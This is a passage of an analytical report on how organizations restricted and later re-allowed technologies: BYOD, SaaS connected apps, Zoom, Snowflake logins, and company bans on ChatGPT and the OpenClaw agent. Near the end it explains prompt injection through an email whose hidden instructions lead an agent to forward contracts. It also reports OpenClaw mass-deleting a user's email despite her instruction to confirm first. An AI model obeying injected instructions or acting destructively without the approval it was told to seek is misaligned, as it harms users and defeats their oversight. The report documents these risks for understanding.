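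Horan said employee-owned devices were not saving IBM money, and an internal survey of several hundred mobile users had found many "blissfully unaware" that popular apps could be security risks. IBM still planned to extend the program to its whole workforce over time, but it blocked particular apps to address the risk. This case is closest to an added condition, although a survey prompted it rather than a publicized breach.

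### How far acceptance went

Surveys of BYOD give very different totals, partly because they count different things. CompTIA, an American technology trade association, and Computer Economics, the research firm whose figures Avasant published, asked companies about their rules. MobileVillage reported CompTIA's results for 2013, and CIO's *Bring your own device fad fading* reported those for 2015. Statistics Canada's *BYOB* (2022) and the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2021* (2021) from DCMS, the British government department then responsible for digital policy, measured whether staff actually used personal devices. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* asked businesses whether they allowed access only through devices the organization owned.

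| Surveyor | What it counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| CompTIA (US) | Companies that allowed no personal devices | 34% in 2013, 53% in 2015 |
| Computer Economics | Organizations that allowed them | 46% in 2015, 50% in 2016, 59% in 2017 |
| Statistics Canada | Businesses with at least one employee using one | 66% in 2017, 63% in 2019, 66% in 2021 |
| DCMS | Businesses with staff regularly using them | 45% in 2016, 53% in 2020, 47% in 2021 |
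| UK government | Businesses that allowed access only from their own devices | 61% in 2024/25, 66% in 2025/26 |

CompTIA's figures suggest that fewer organizations allowed personal devices over time, while Computer Economics' figures suggest that more did. The two nearly agree about 2015, when 47% and 46% of organizations allowed them, but the 2013 level is in doubt. If two thirds of companies allowed personal devices in 2013, as CompTIA reported, about a fifth of all companies withdrew permission within two years. Some of those may have restored it by 2017, in which case they had only paused it. But Gartner's figure of 34% for smartphone programs in 2013 suggests a much lower starting point, at least for formal programs. CompTIA also surveyed different companies each time, so the size of any retreat is uncertain.

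CompTIA and an outside analyst, Jack Gold, explained the retreat by saying that companies had saved less money than they expected and had started to issue the iPhones and Android phones that employees wanted. Breaches had little to do with their explanations, though Gold added that companies had become more cautious about the risks. A company that retreated for these reasons resembles Dropbox or 37signals, which left the cloud over costs, except that CompTIA's category included only companies that actually banned personal devices.

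Two thirds of British businesses now say they allow access only from company-owned devices, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that personal phones became accepted at work. The five-point rise since the previous year came largely from businesses with fewer than ten employees, and may partly reverse an earlier dip. Unless the use of personal devices has fallen a great deal since 2021, some British businesses with this rule must have employees who break it. DCMS cautioned that employers may not know how staff at home access work files.

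*Bitglass study finds security gaps continue to be pervasive* (PCR, 2021) reports a higher figure, with 82% of organizations saying they enabled BYOD at least to some extent. But Bitglass sold security products for personal devices, and "to some extent" could include a single department. The official surveys are a better guide. They show actual use at roughly half to two thirds of businesses, with little change over several years. By comparison, almost every organization in Flexera's surveys used a public cloud.

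### Gartner's forecast for 2017

In an April 2013 report, Gartner predicted that half of employers would require employees to supply their own device for work by 2017. In the same report, it estimated that 38% of companies would stop providing devices by 2016, 40% would offer both company and personal devices, and 15% would never allow personal ones. To reach half by 2017, another 12% of companies would have needed to stop providing devices in about a year.

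The closest test is Samsung's *Are the Days of BYOD Over?* (2018), a survey of American executives by Oxford Economics. It found that 31% of organizations relied entirely on employees' own phones, 52% gave phones to some employees and 17% gave them to everyone. By that measure, the forecast was 19 points too high. Samsung had an interest in a low figure for BYOD, but CompTIA found that even fewer companies, only 7% in 2015, left devices entirely to employees.

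Gartner could argue that some of the 52% also count, since a company that gives phones to its sales team may require everyone else to use their own. That would make the forecast correct as worded, but the underlying expectation that many companies would stop buying phones would still be wrong.

Gartner correctly predicted that employees would use their personal phones heavily for work. In its 2016 survey of 9,592 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, only 23% had a company smartphone, and more than half of those who used a smartphone at work relied solely on their own. But Gartner overestimated how often companies would stop issuing phones instead of allowing both arrangements. One missed forecast isn't enough to tell us how much to discount analysts' predictions about AI agents in general. However, cloud customers also overestimated how fast they would move to the cloud, and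 in both cases the old way of working continued alongside the new one.

### Fines for unrecorded messages

American financial firms faced much stronger pressure to tighten their rules. Brokers and investment advisers must keep records of business communications so that regulators can inspect them. But bankers were discussing business on their own phones, in texts and WhatsApp messages that their employers did not record. Regulators call these off-channel communications.

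In December 2021 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $200 million over such messages, two and a half times the fine Capital One's regulator imposed for its data breach. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed $1.1 billion in penalties on a group of large firms, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, added $710 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *16 firms must pay $2B over text message violations* (2022). Another round of penalties in August 2023 cost 11 companies $549 million, Legal Dive reported.

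By autumn 2024 the SEC alone had charged more than 100 firms and collected more than $2 billion in penalties, according to figures quoted in BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues*. In January 2025 another 12 firms agreed to pay more than $63 million. Adding the CFTC's penalties from 2022 and August 2023 brings the total to more than $3 billion.

The average fine shrank over time. In August 2023 the SEC put the total at over $1.5 billion from 30 enforcement actions, or about $50 million each, a total that *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) repeats. In fiscal 2024 more than 70 firms paid just over $600 million, or less than $9 million each. The SEC had moved from the largest banks to smaller firms and had promised better treatment to firms that reported themselves.

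Many of the banks already had rules against sending business messages on unapproved apps, but employees, including supervisors, ignored them, and the banks did little to stop them. After the fines, banks that settled in 2022 agreed to hire consultants to review how they kept messages from personal phones. Some banks installed software that records texts and WhatsApp conversations, and Morgan Stanley penalized some employees financially. Bankers could often keep using their own phones for work as long as business messages went through a recorded channel.

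Most of these firms in effect added a condition to their permission by enforcing a written rule they had not enforced before. Any bank that banned all business on personal phones may have reversed its permission, but the settlements do not show how many did. The distinction matters for the forecast because over $3 billion in penalties pushed firms to record messages but did not require them to ban personal phones.

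The pressure may have lasted only about three years. Briz, Magee and Kernisky (2024), in *A Long Winter's Nap?*, thought new leadership at the SEC might end the campaign, and White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* described the January 2025 charges as possibly the last. Fewer fines would weaken the incentive to check on employees, but would not by themselves end the duty to keep records or cause banks to remove software they had already installed. The settlements show what firms promised to do, but they are poor evidence of how their bankers were sending messages two years later.

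### TikTok bans on work devices

Governments banned a single app, TikTok, from work phones because they feared that China's government could obtain users' data. At the time, the Chinese company ByteDance owned the video service. Congress ordered TikTok off US federal devices in December 2022. Britain banned it from government devices in March 2023 but not from ministers' and officials' personal phones.

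In February 2023, the European Commission went further and told staff to delete TikTok from their work phones and from personal phones enrolled in its device management system. Employees could keep the app on their own phones, but they would lose access to the Commission's email and other work applications. A US rule of June 2023 likewise barred TikTok from phones that federal contractors' employees owned, if they used them for work on a government contract.

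The American and European bans both lasted more than two years. They count as reversals of the permission to run TikTok, but as added conditions on the wider practice of using phones at work, since employees kept their phones and their access to email. Device management made it easier to enforce a ban on a single app on personal phones. Without it, the Commission would have had to trust its staff to delete the app or block their phones from its systems altogether.

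## SaaS and connected apps: standing access that outlived its justification

Software as a service (SaaS) runs on the supplier's servers, and customers use it through a web browser, usually for a subscription fee. Salesforce, which stores companies' customer and sales records, is a well-known example. A sales manager could start using such a product with a credit card and an email address, without asking the IT department to install anything, so security staff often learned about it after a department had come to depend on it. Employees also connected these products to one another, and the connections could keep working for years after they were no longer needed.

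### How unapproved software got in

In a 2013 survey by the research firm Frost & Sullivan for the security company McAfee, more than 80% of respondents admitted using SaaS products at work that their employer had not approved. Two years later, the network equipment maker Cisco reported that IT departments thought their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while Cisco measured 730. Both McAfee and Cisco sold tools for controlling such software, so they had an interest in alarming figures. Cisco also counted a website that one person had tried once the same as a product that a whole department relied on. But even if nine in ten of those services were trivial, 73 would remain, more than the 51 that IT departments estimated.

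Shadow IT persisted as companies got used to the cloud. Gartner estimated that in 2022, 41% of employees obtained, modified or built technology that their IT department could not see. This measure is broader than the earlier ones because it includes tools that employees made themselves, so we can't use it to tell whether the problem grew or shrank. But it suggests that a company's official list of permissions was still a poor guide to what its employees had connected.

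### What happens when an employee clicks "allow"

Suppose a salesperson wants an outside scheduling app to read her customer records in Salesforce. She could give the app her password, but then it could do anything she can do. Most services use OAuth instead, a protocol that lets one service give another limited access without sharing a password. It typically works like this:

1. She clicks a button in the scheduling app, which sends her browser to Salesforce's login page with a list of the permissions the app wants, called scopes.
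2. She logs in to Salesforce, using a second factor such as a code from her phone if her company requires one. The app never sees her password.
3. Salesforce shows her the scopes, and she clicks "Allow."
4. Salesforce issues the app an access token, a stored credential that the app presents whenever it asks for data. It often issues a refresh token too, which the app can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.
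5. The app now works without her. It can read records at night or while she is on vacation, and nobody asks her again.

The second factor protects only the login. Anyone who copies the tokens from the app's servers can use them without her password or her phone, and the requests look to Salesforce like the app's normal work.

Connected apps can have very broad permissions. According to Veeam's *Changing Connected App Tokens* (2025), a guide to software that backs up Salesforce data, the connection needs "full" access and the right to make requests at any time. Both are reasonable for a backup program, which must copy everything and usually runs unattended. But anyone who stole its token would have the same access, which could cover nearly all of the company's records if an administrator had set up the connection.

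Withdrawing a grant is technically easy. Salesforce administrators can view a list of connected apps with the number of users for each, and blocking an app ends its sessions at once, according to Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025). The obstacles are mostly practical. An employee who stops using an app has no reason to disconnect it, and the connection may remain after she leaves the company. An administrator who finds it later may not know what would break without it. People will blame him if he removes it and a sales report fails, but probably not if he leaves it alone.

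Shashwat Sehgal, who heads the access management company P0 Security, claims in TechNadu's *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security* that "access decisions made for speed tend to become permanent." He says most teams took months or years to clean up excessive access in the early cloud, and he expects companies to repeat the mistake with agents. P0 sells a remedy, and Sehgal relies on experience rather than data, but the incentives companies face make his claim plausible.

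### The Zoom bans of spring 2020

Some organizations did ban a SaaS product outright when its security became a scandal. *Zoom backlash intensifies as companies from Daimler to BofA institute bans* (Wu, Savov and Nguyen, 2020) reported that Zoom, a video-calling service, grew from at most 10 million daily meeting participants before 2020 to 300 million by late April that year, because the pandemic had closed offices and schools. Strangers broke into meetings to harass people, and researchers warned that hackers could eavesdrop.

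Google, SpaceX, NASA and Taiwan's government agencies were among the organizations that banned Zoom, according to TechRepublic's *Who has banned Zoom?* Other reported bans were closer to warnings or added conditions. Bank of America required its bankers to get approval before using Zoom with clients, and Ericsson's staff had to check that outside parties accepted the risk. Several organizations gave up very little by banning Zoom. Google told employees to use its own video service, and the carmaker Daimler, which prohibited Zoom "until further notice," had never been a corporate customer and already had Microsoft Teams.

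New York City's schools gave up more when the education department banned Zoom on April 3, 2020, eleven days after more than a million students started learning from home. Chalkbeat's *NYC allows Zoom (once again) for remote learning* reported that some schools stopped live teaching and others ignored the ban, hoping officials would change their minds. The board that votes on the department's contracts moved its own meeting to another service and had to postpone it after an hour of technical problems.

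The department lifted the ban on May 6. By then Zoom had improved its encryption and agreed to build a version for the city. Teachers and students had to log in with department accounts, only hosts could share their screens, and anyone a host had removed could not rejoin. Singapore had also banned Zoom in schools, then added safeguards and lifted its ban within weeks.

Regulators then set conditions that covered other customers too. The day after the city's decision, New York's attorney general announced that Zoom had agreed to add security features for users across the country (Education Week, 2020). In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized a settlement over allegations that Zoom had misled consumers about its security. The FTC order requires Zoom to check software updates for security flaws before release and to have an outside assessor examine its security program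 every two years.

Around the time of the settlement, Zoom had about 467,100 customers with more than ten employees, up roughly 470% in a year. The pandemic would have produced enormous growth anyway, and we can't tell from the total whether Daimler or NASA came back. But the bans clearly did not spread to most of Zoom's potential customers.

### Snowflake and the slow end of password-only logins

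Snowflake stores and analyzes companies' data in the cloud. From April 2024, a criminal group logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords and copied their data to use for extortion. The security firm Mandiant said the attacks had potentially exposed as many as 165 companies, CyberScoop reported. The passwords came from malware on computers outside Snowflake's systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, and the group had not broken into Snowflake itself.

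Some of the passwords were several years old. They still worked because customers had neither changed them nor turned on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Snowflake offered this protection but did not require it. Under shared responsibility, the weak logins were therefore the customers' mistake, much like Capital One's firewall.

In June 2024 Snowflake said it was working on a plan to require customers to log in with a second factor. That October it made a second factor the default for new accounts, and it later promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025, for both people and software. It presented the deadline as part of a voluntary pledge to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

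Snowflake pushed that deadline back. In May 2025 it said that logins through outside analysis tools would be exempt until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). It also replaced its first mandatory change with a later one, according to *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Replaced)*. In October 2025 it moved the final date again, from August to October 2026, after customers complained that the earlier milestones were too complex. *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out this timetable, which still exempts trial accounts and the accounts customers use to share data with outsiders.

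The final date was eleven months later than Snowflake had promised, and about two and a half years after the thefts began. As late as March 2026, Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) said that passwords alone might be appropriate for certain uses. Snowflake revised the timetable so many times that it is weak evidence that every customer met the last deadline.

Much of the difficulty came from software that logged in to Snowflake automatically. A person can start using a phone code in a few minutes, but someone has to find and rewrite each program that relies on a stored password. Customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. Snowflake's product revenue rose by about 30% in the year to January 2025, though some unhappy customers may have stayed because large data systems are hard to move.

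### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025 Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, publicly objected to the way SaaS products connect to one another. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) gives the example of an AI service that organizes calendars and has read-only access to a company's email. The service is useful as long as it is secure, but anyone who breaks into it can read confidential messages. Companies used to keep several barriers between the internet and their internal systems. Opet argued that access tokens had reduced these to a single check. Over the previous three years, incidents at its suppliers had led the bank to cut some of them off.

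Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new products and to make secure settings the default. He also wanted continuous evidence that their controls worked, because he did not think annual compliance checks were enough. Many customers relied on periodic audits, so this challenged one of the arrangements that had made cloud computing acceptable. He listed some partial solutions, such as running a supplier's software on the customer's own servers or in the customer's own cloud account.

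He asked other customers to "reject these integration models without better solutions." He did not ask them to give up SaaS, which he said was often the only way they could buy software. A customer who followed his advice would have refused a connection until the supplier offered a safer one. Refusing would have put much more pressure on suppliers than another survey about security worries.

The letter created a buzz at that spring's RSA Conference, a large security event, and well after it, according to *Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025). SC Media's commentary *Why JP Morgan Chase's Patrick Opet's letter at RSAC hit a nerve* argued that Opet had voiced a frustration many security leaders shared. An effect on suppliers is much harder to see. Snowflake had already announced its login rules, and Salesforce did not mention the letter when it explained its September 2025 limits on connected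 apps. JPMorgan may have won concessions in private contracts, but too few customers rejected token-based connections to limit the theft that followed in August.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift was an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an intruder got into the account where Salesloft kept its code between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens.

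With those tokens, the intruder exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and Snowflake. A forgotten connection to Drift could therefore expose systems that had never been connected to it.

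Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesforce's first public notice, on August 26, had mentioned only "a small number" of customers. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Cloudflare, which all sell security products, confirmed that the intruder had reached their Salesforce data. If these companies left the connection in place, customers with less security expertise probably did too.

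The suppliers reacted quickly once they knew. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts, and it disabled Drift's connection to its workplace software. The same day, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) announced that Salesforce had disconnected Drift and, some hours later, that it had disconnected every other Salesloft product. Salesforce reconnected the others on September 7, after Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs, but Drift stayed disconnected.

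In March 2026 Clari + Salesloft, the merged company that owned Drift, announced that it would gradually retire the product. It presented this as a move to better technology, so it's unclear how much the theft contributed. Either way, it referred Drift's customers to a more capable AI product from 1mind, whose agents talk to buyers on websites and join video calls.

Changing suppliers would not have solved the underlying problem either. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft's Drift Data Breach* pointed out that Salesloft's competitors all depended heavily on connections to other software.

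In September 2025, Salesforce tightened its general rules so that, by default, most users could no longer connect an app that their company's administrators had not installed. The change addressed a different attack, in which criminals persuaded employees to authorize a fake version of a Salesforce tool for moving data. It would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because customers had installed Drift themselves. Users who had already authorized an uninstalled app could keep using it in most cases, probably because cutting off access would have disrupted many customers' daily work.

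Thieves used the same method again. In November 2025 Salesforce revoked the tokens of apps from Gainsight, another supplier (ITPro, *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*). Customers of one Gainsight product could reconnect it from late December (Pingoru, 2025, *Gainsight PX incident*). In June 2026 a breach at Klue, which collects information about competitors for sales teams, affected at least five security companies (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*).

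By July 2026 Microsoft had added closer monitoring and risk scores for connected apps to one of its security products, according to SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026). These tools can help a customer find a dangerous connection, but someone still has to decide to remove it. Almost a year after the Drift thefts, companies were still letting outside apps hold access tokens for their customer records.

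### Who imposed the changes

The table classifies these outcomes for the particular product or practice. Like the TikTok bans, they look different for the wider class of technology.

| Product or practice | What changed | Who imposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom in New York City schools | Banned for 33 days, then allowed through department accounts | Customer | Pause, then added condition |
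| Zoom generally | New security features and outside assessments | State and federal regulators | Added condition |
| Password-only logins to Snowflake | Second factor for people, no passwords for software | Supplier | Added condition on access to data |
| Salesloft products other than Drift | Disconnected from Salesforce for ten days | Supplier of the connected system | Pause |
| Drift | Disconnected from August 2025, product later retired | Supplier of the connected system | Too early to call a reversal |
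| Gainsight PX | Disconnected from Salesforce for about five weeks | Supplier of the connected system | Pause |
| Uninstalled apps in Salesforce | Blocked by default, with exceptions | Supplier of the connected system | Added condition |

Drift would have to stay disconnected until late August 2027 to meet the two-year threshold, and even then only one product's permission would have been reversed. Daimler's ban on Zoom is not in the table because Daimler had not previously approved Zoom for company use, so it's doubtful that the ban withdrew any permission. None of these events led to a general reversal, or even a general pause, for video calls, cloud data storage or connected apps as a whole.

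Suppliers imposed most of the changes after 2020. Salesforce could disconnect Drift for every customer at once, while each customer's security team would first have had to discover that somebody had connected it. Salesforce also lost little, since its customers were the ones who had to manage without Drift's features. Snowflake was in a harder position because its new login rules created work for its own paying customers, and it gave them more time when they complained. A supplier is therefore likely to act faster against another company's product than against its own customers' habits.

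Public records somewhat exaggerate the suppliers' role, because a bank that quietly disconnected Drift in 2024, or refused to reconnect Salesloft in September 2025, would not appear in any of these sources. Still, a forecaster who only asked companies about their own plans would have missed the fastest withdrawals of access in 2025, because Salesforce and Google made those decisions for their customers.

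## Company bans on ChatGPT in 2023 and on OpenClaw in 2026

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, employees at many companies started using it in a browser without asking anyone, as they had with SaaS products, and some pasted in confidential material. Several well-known companies blocked it in early 2023. Three years later, several companies blocked OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can operate a person's computer. Some of the ChatGPT bans have since ended, so they give a rough idea of how long a large company takes to allow something it first refused.

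### How long the ChatGPT bans lasted

Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023) is the source for most of the companies in the table. Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* adds the chipmaker SK Hynix and the steelmaker Posco. Approval here means broadly rolling out ChatGPT, or a tool built on a comparable outside model, in at least one division.

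| Company | Restricted | Stated reason or trigger | Scope | Approved tool | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | February 2023 | Standard controls on outside software | ChatGPT, all staff | July 2024 | 17 |
| Apple | May 2023 | Fear of leaks | ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and other outside AI tools | November 2025 | 30 |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2023 | Leaks by its own staff | Generative AI on work devices and networks | June 2026 | 37 |
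| SK Hynix | By May 2023 | Fear of leaks | AI services | None by June 2026 | At least 37 |
| Verizon | February 2023 | Risk to customer data and source code | Corporate systems | Not looked up | |
| Bank of America | By February 2023 | Stricter rules on communications | Business use | Not looked up | |
| Goldman Sachs | By February 2023 | Standard controls on outside software | Staff access | Not looked up | |
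| Deutsche Bank | By February 2023 | Fear of leaks | Staff access | Not looked up | |
| Citigroup | By May 2023 | Standard controls on outside software | Staff access | Not looked up | |
| Northrop Grumman | Early 2023 | Tool not yet vetted | Staff access | Not looked up | |
| Calix | April 2023 | Samsung's leaks | All business functions and devices | Not looked up | |
| Posco | By May 2023 | Fear of leaks | AI services | Not looked up | |
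| Amazon | January 2023 | Answers that resembled internal data | Warning about confidential data, no ban | Never banned | |

The bans at the three companies with both a start and an end date lasted a median of 30 months. Adding SK Hynix, which was still only considering ChatGPT in June 2026, puts the median between 30 and 37 months. The other eight companies that imposed bans have no end date in the table, and including them could move the median a long way in either direction.

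The end dates are also debatable. JPMorgan's end date is when it launched LLM Suite, its own version of ChatGPT, for "many" employees in one division (Fortune, 2024). Apple's end date comes from MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026), which describes an internal assistant that includes Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If Apple's staff had another approved tool earlier, 30 months is too long. Samsung relaxed its rules for some departments in May 2025, and using that date would reduce the three-company median to 24 months.

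Fortune linked only two of the bans to a specific leak, Samsung's in both cases. JPMorgan's restriction did not follow any single incident, according to a source in Semafor's *The companies now banning their workers from using ChatGPT*. Bank of America added ChatGPT to its list of unauthorized apps while banks were tightening their rules after fines for unrecorded messages. Penalties involving one technology can therefore make companies more cautious about the next one.

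Many of these companies had never approved ChatGPT, so it's doubtful, as with Daimler's ban on Zoom, that they withdrew a permission. Samsung clearly did withdraw one.

### Samsung's ban and its end

Samsung initially banned ChatGPT but then lifted the ban, according to CPO Magazine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 768* dates the change to March 11, 2023. Samsung's chip division found three leaks within 20 days of allowing the chatbot, according to an Economist Korea report reproduced in translation in *Concerns turned into reality* (Dissent, 2023). Two leaks involved information about equipment, including programs for measuring it and for tracking defective chips, and the third involved a meeting. One employee reportedly uploaded source code to get help with a faulty database, and another reportedly shared an entire meeting so that ChatGPT could write the minutes.

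Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. Then, on May 1, it banned generative AI tools in its Device Experience division, which makes phones and appliances. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reported that the ban covered computers, tablets and phones at work. Employees could still use chatbots elsewhere but could not enter company information.

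Samsung worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data stored on other companies' servers, and that a chatbot might reveal the data to other users, according to The Japan Times (2023). In an internal survey, 65% of respondents said such services were a security risk. At the time, OpenAI trained its models on users' prompts unless they opted out. It was unclear whether anyone outside Samsung had ever seen the leaked material, so the company was acting on a possible harm when it banned the tools.

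Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung threatened to discipline or dismiss employees who broke its rules, but called the ban temporary. In the meantime, Samsung developed its own model, Gauss. According to Farooqui (2025), several Samsung companies had restored ChatGPT access for some employees by May 2025, mostly in departments that worked with AI.

Samsung then tested outside tools with about 2,500 employees, according to Kim's *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* (2026). On June 12, 2026, it opened ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the whole Device Experience division. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reported that the chip division had not yet set a schedule. But a day later, Song wrote in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (2026) that the chip division was already using Claude and planned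 to add ChatGPT that month.

Later in June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that all of Samsung Electronics' employees in Korea, and everyone in its Device Experience division worldwide, would get ChatGPT and Codex. Three years after banning a chatbot that answered questions, Samsung had approved Codex, an agent that can do some of the work itself, including writing and debugging code and building automated workflows.

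The ban lasted long enough to count as a reversal for most of the division, though for the departments that regained access by May 2025 it may have been a pause of almost exactly two years. A company can therefore make a reversal in this sense and still return to the technology later.

### What made approval possible

Companies wanted assurance that a supplier would not train its models on their data. Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer, gave this as a reason for the bank's early caution, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war*. The bank built a portal, LLM Suite, so that employees could use outside models while the bank kept control of its data. NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* reported that the portal was soon available to more than 60,000 people.

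Apple kept even more control. Enchanté runs on employees' computers or private servers, and *Claude at Apple* (2026) quotes the journalist Mark Gurman as saying that Apple has custom versions of Claude on its own servers. Samsung chose ChatGPT Enterprise, which lets a company manage its users and includes data protection and security controls.

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, months after Samsung's ban, and promised not to train on customers' business data by default. That promise was not enough for Samsung, which waited almost three years to approve the product. It did so only after its executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had called for wider use of outside AI, so pressure from executives probably mattered too, as it did with the iPhone. When Samsung approved it, SK Hynix's chief executive was also considering ChatGPT Enterprise, but planned to start with work that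 did not involve technology the Korean state considers strategically important.

There is little evidence about how many employees used ChatGPT during the bans. The security company Cyberhaven found in early 2023 that many workers at its client companies were pasting source code, client data and other confidential material into the chatbot, according to an article republished by CISO2CISO. That study did not report separately on companies with bans. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026) asserts that employees kept trying to use ChatGPT despite bans, either directly or through intermediary services. Sergey was writing for a security company and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because employees have a history of using unapproved software.

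### What OpenClaw asked for

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, originally called Clawdbot, in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can start tasks without being asked. Within 60 days, 250,000 users had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Sergey.

To work as designed, OpenClaw needs the user's passwords, browser history, cookies and all the files on the computer, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. It also needs the keys that let programs use other services. Cookies can keep a browser logged in to a website, so a thief who copies them may not need the password. An OpenClaw user may be letting the agent do nearly everything she can do on her computer, whereas an employee who connects a scheduling app to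 Salesforce at least sees a list of what the app may access.

Suppose she asks OpenClaw to sort her email, and an attacker sends her a message with hidden instructions to forward her contracts. The agent has to read the message to sort it, and may then obey the instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenClaw combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), warned that any system with all three is vulnerable to such theft.

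OpenClaw can also cause damage without an attacker. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said that OpenClaw had started mass-deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction required human approval, but it relied on the model to follow it because no separate control enforced it.

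Some users increased the risk by leaving the agent's control page open to the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these installations and said an intruder could read every credential the agent used.

### Who banned OpenClaw

In early February 2026 three Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told employees not to use OpenClaw at work. According to Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, Kakao banned the agent on its internal network and work devices, saying it wanted to protect its information assets. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reported that Microsoft's AI safety team considered the agent too vulnerable for companies to use.

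Meta had banned OpenClaw by mid-February, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Sergey also names Google but gives no details. The Korean bans and Meta's came before Yue's accident, so these companies, like most that banned ChatGPT, did not wait for a spectacular failure.

China's response was less uniform. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network, but other notices required only prior approval. Tencent and other Chinese companies released their own versions, and several local governments offered subsidies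 to firms that built on the software. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, which suggests that China did not want to stop all use.

Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise* in late September 2026 that IT departments in most organizations still banned platforms like OpenClaw by default. He cited no survey, and he had a reason to stress the problem because he was announcing a version designed to overcome their objections. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing that version internally. OpenAI already let OpenClaw agents access its codebases, and one of its engineers said an agent could find a fault, write a repair and merge it into the code. It is unclear whether the Korean and Chinese bans still stood by then, and in any case they were too recent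 to count as reversals.

Companies that banned OpenClaw did not necessarily reject agents in general. By March, Meta's employees had an internal tool called MyClaw, which could read their work files and chat logs. eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* reported that it could also contact colleagues for them. By June, Naver had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to its whole engineering unit, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic opens a Seoul office as Claude spreads through Korean giants* (2026). That was at most about four months after Naver banned OpenClaw, compared with a median of 30 months for the chatbots. Two companies are too few to show a trend, and either may have used such tools before banning OpenClaw.

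### From leaking data to taking actions

Companies banned ChatGPT mainly to keep their data from leaving the company. A supplier could largely address that concern with a contract and private servers, neither of which made the chatbot less useful. OpenClaw can leak data too, but it also acts inside a company's systems, and a promise not to train on Yue's email would not have stopped an agent from deleting it.

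Companies therefore need controls on what the agent can do. Lin's controls combine narrower permissions, sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off environment, and reviews of its work by AI models. But Krebs on Security noted that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, so each limit makes it less useful. This could make agents harder to approve than chatbots. The examples of Meta and Naver suggest that companies will still approve some agents quickly if they control the software or can buy it from an established supplier.

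OpenClaw, a free program, also had no supplier with whom a company could negotiate a contract when the bans began. Nobody could disconnect it for every user at once, the way Salesforce had disconnected Drift. Each employer therefore had to write and enforce its own rule.

### Bans that nobody announces

Journalists are much more likely to report a famous company's ban than its later approval, and they rarely notice when an unknown company keeps blocking a tool. SK Hynix's continuing restriction came up in an article about other companies relaxing their rules. Published lists of bans also contain errors. Several included Amazon, but the company told HR Brew that its employees were allowed to use ChatGPT (*These companies have banned or limited ChatGPT at work*, 2023).

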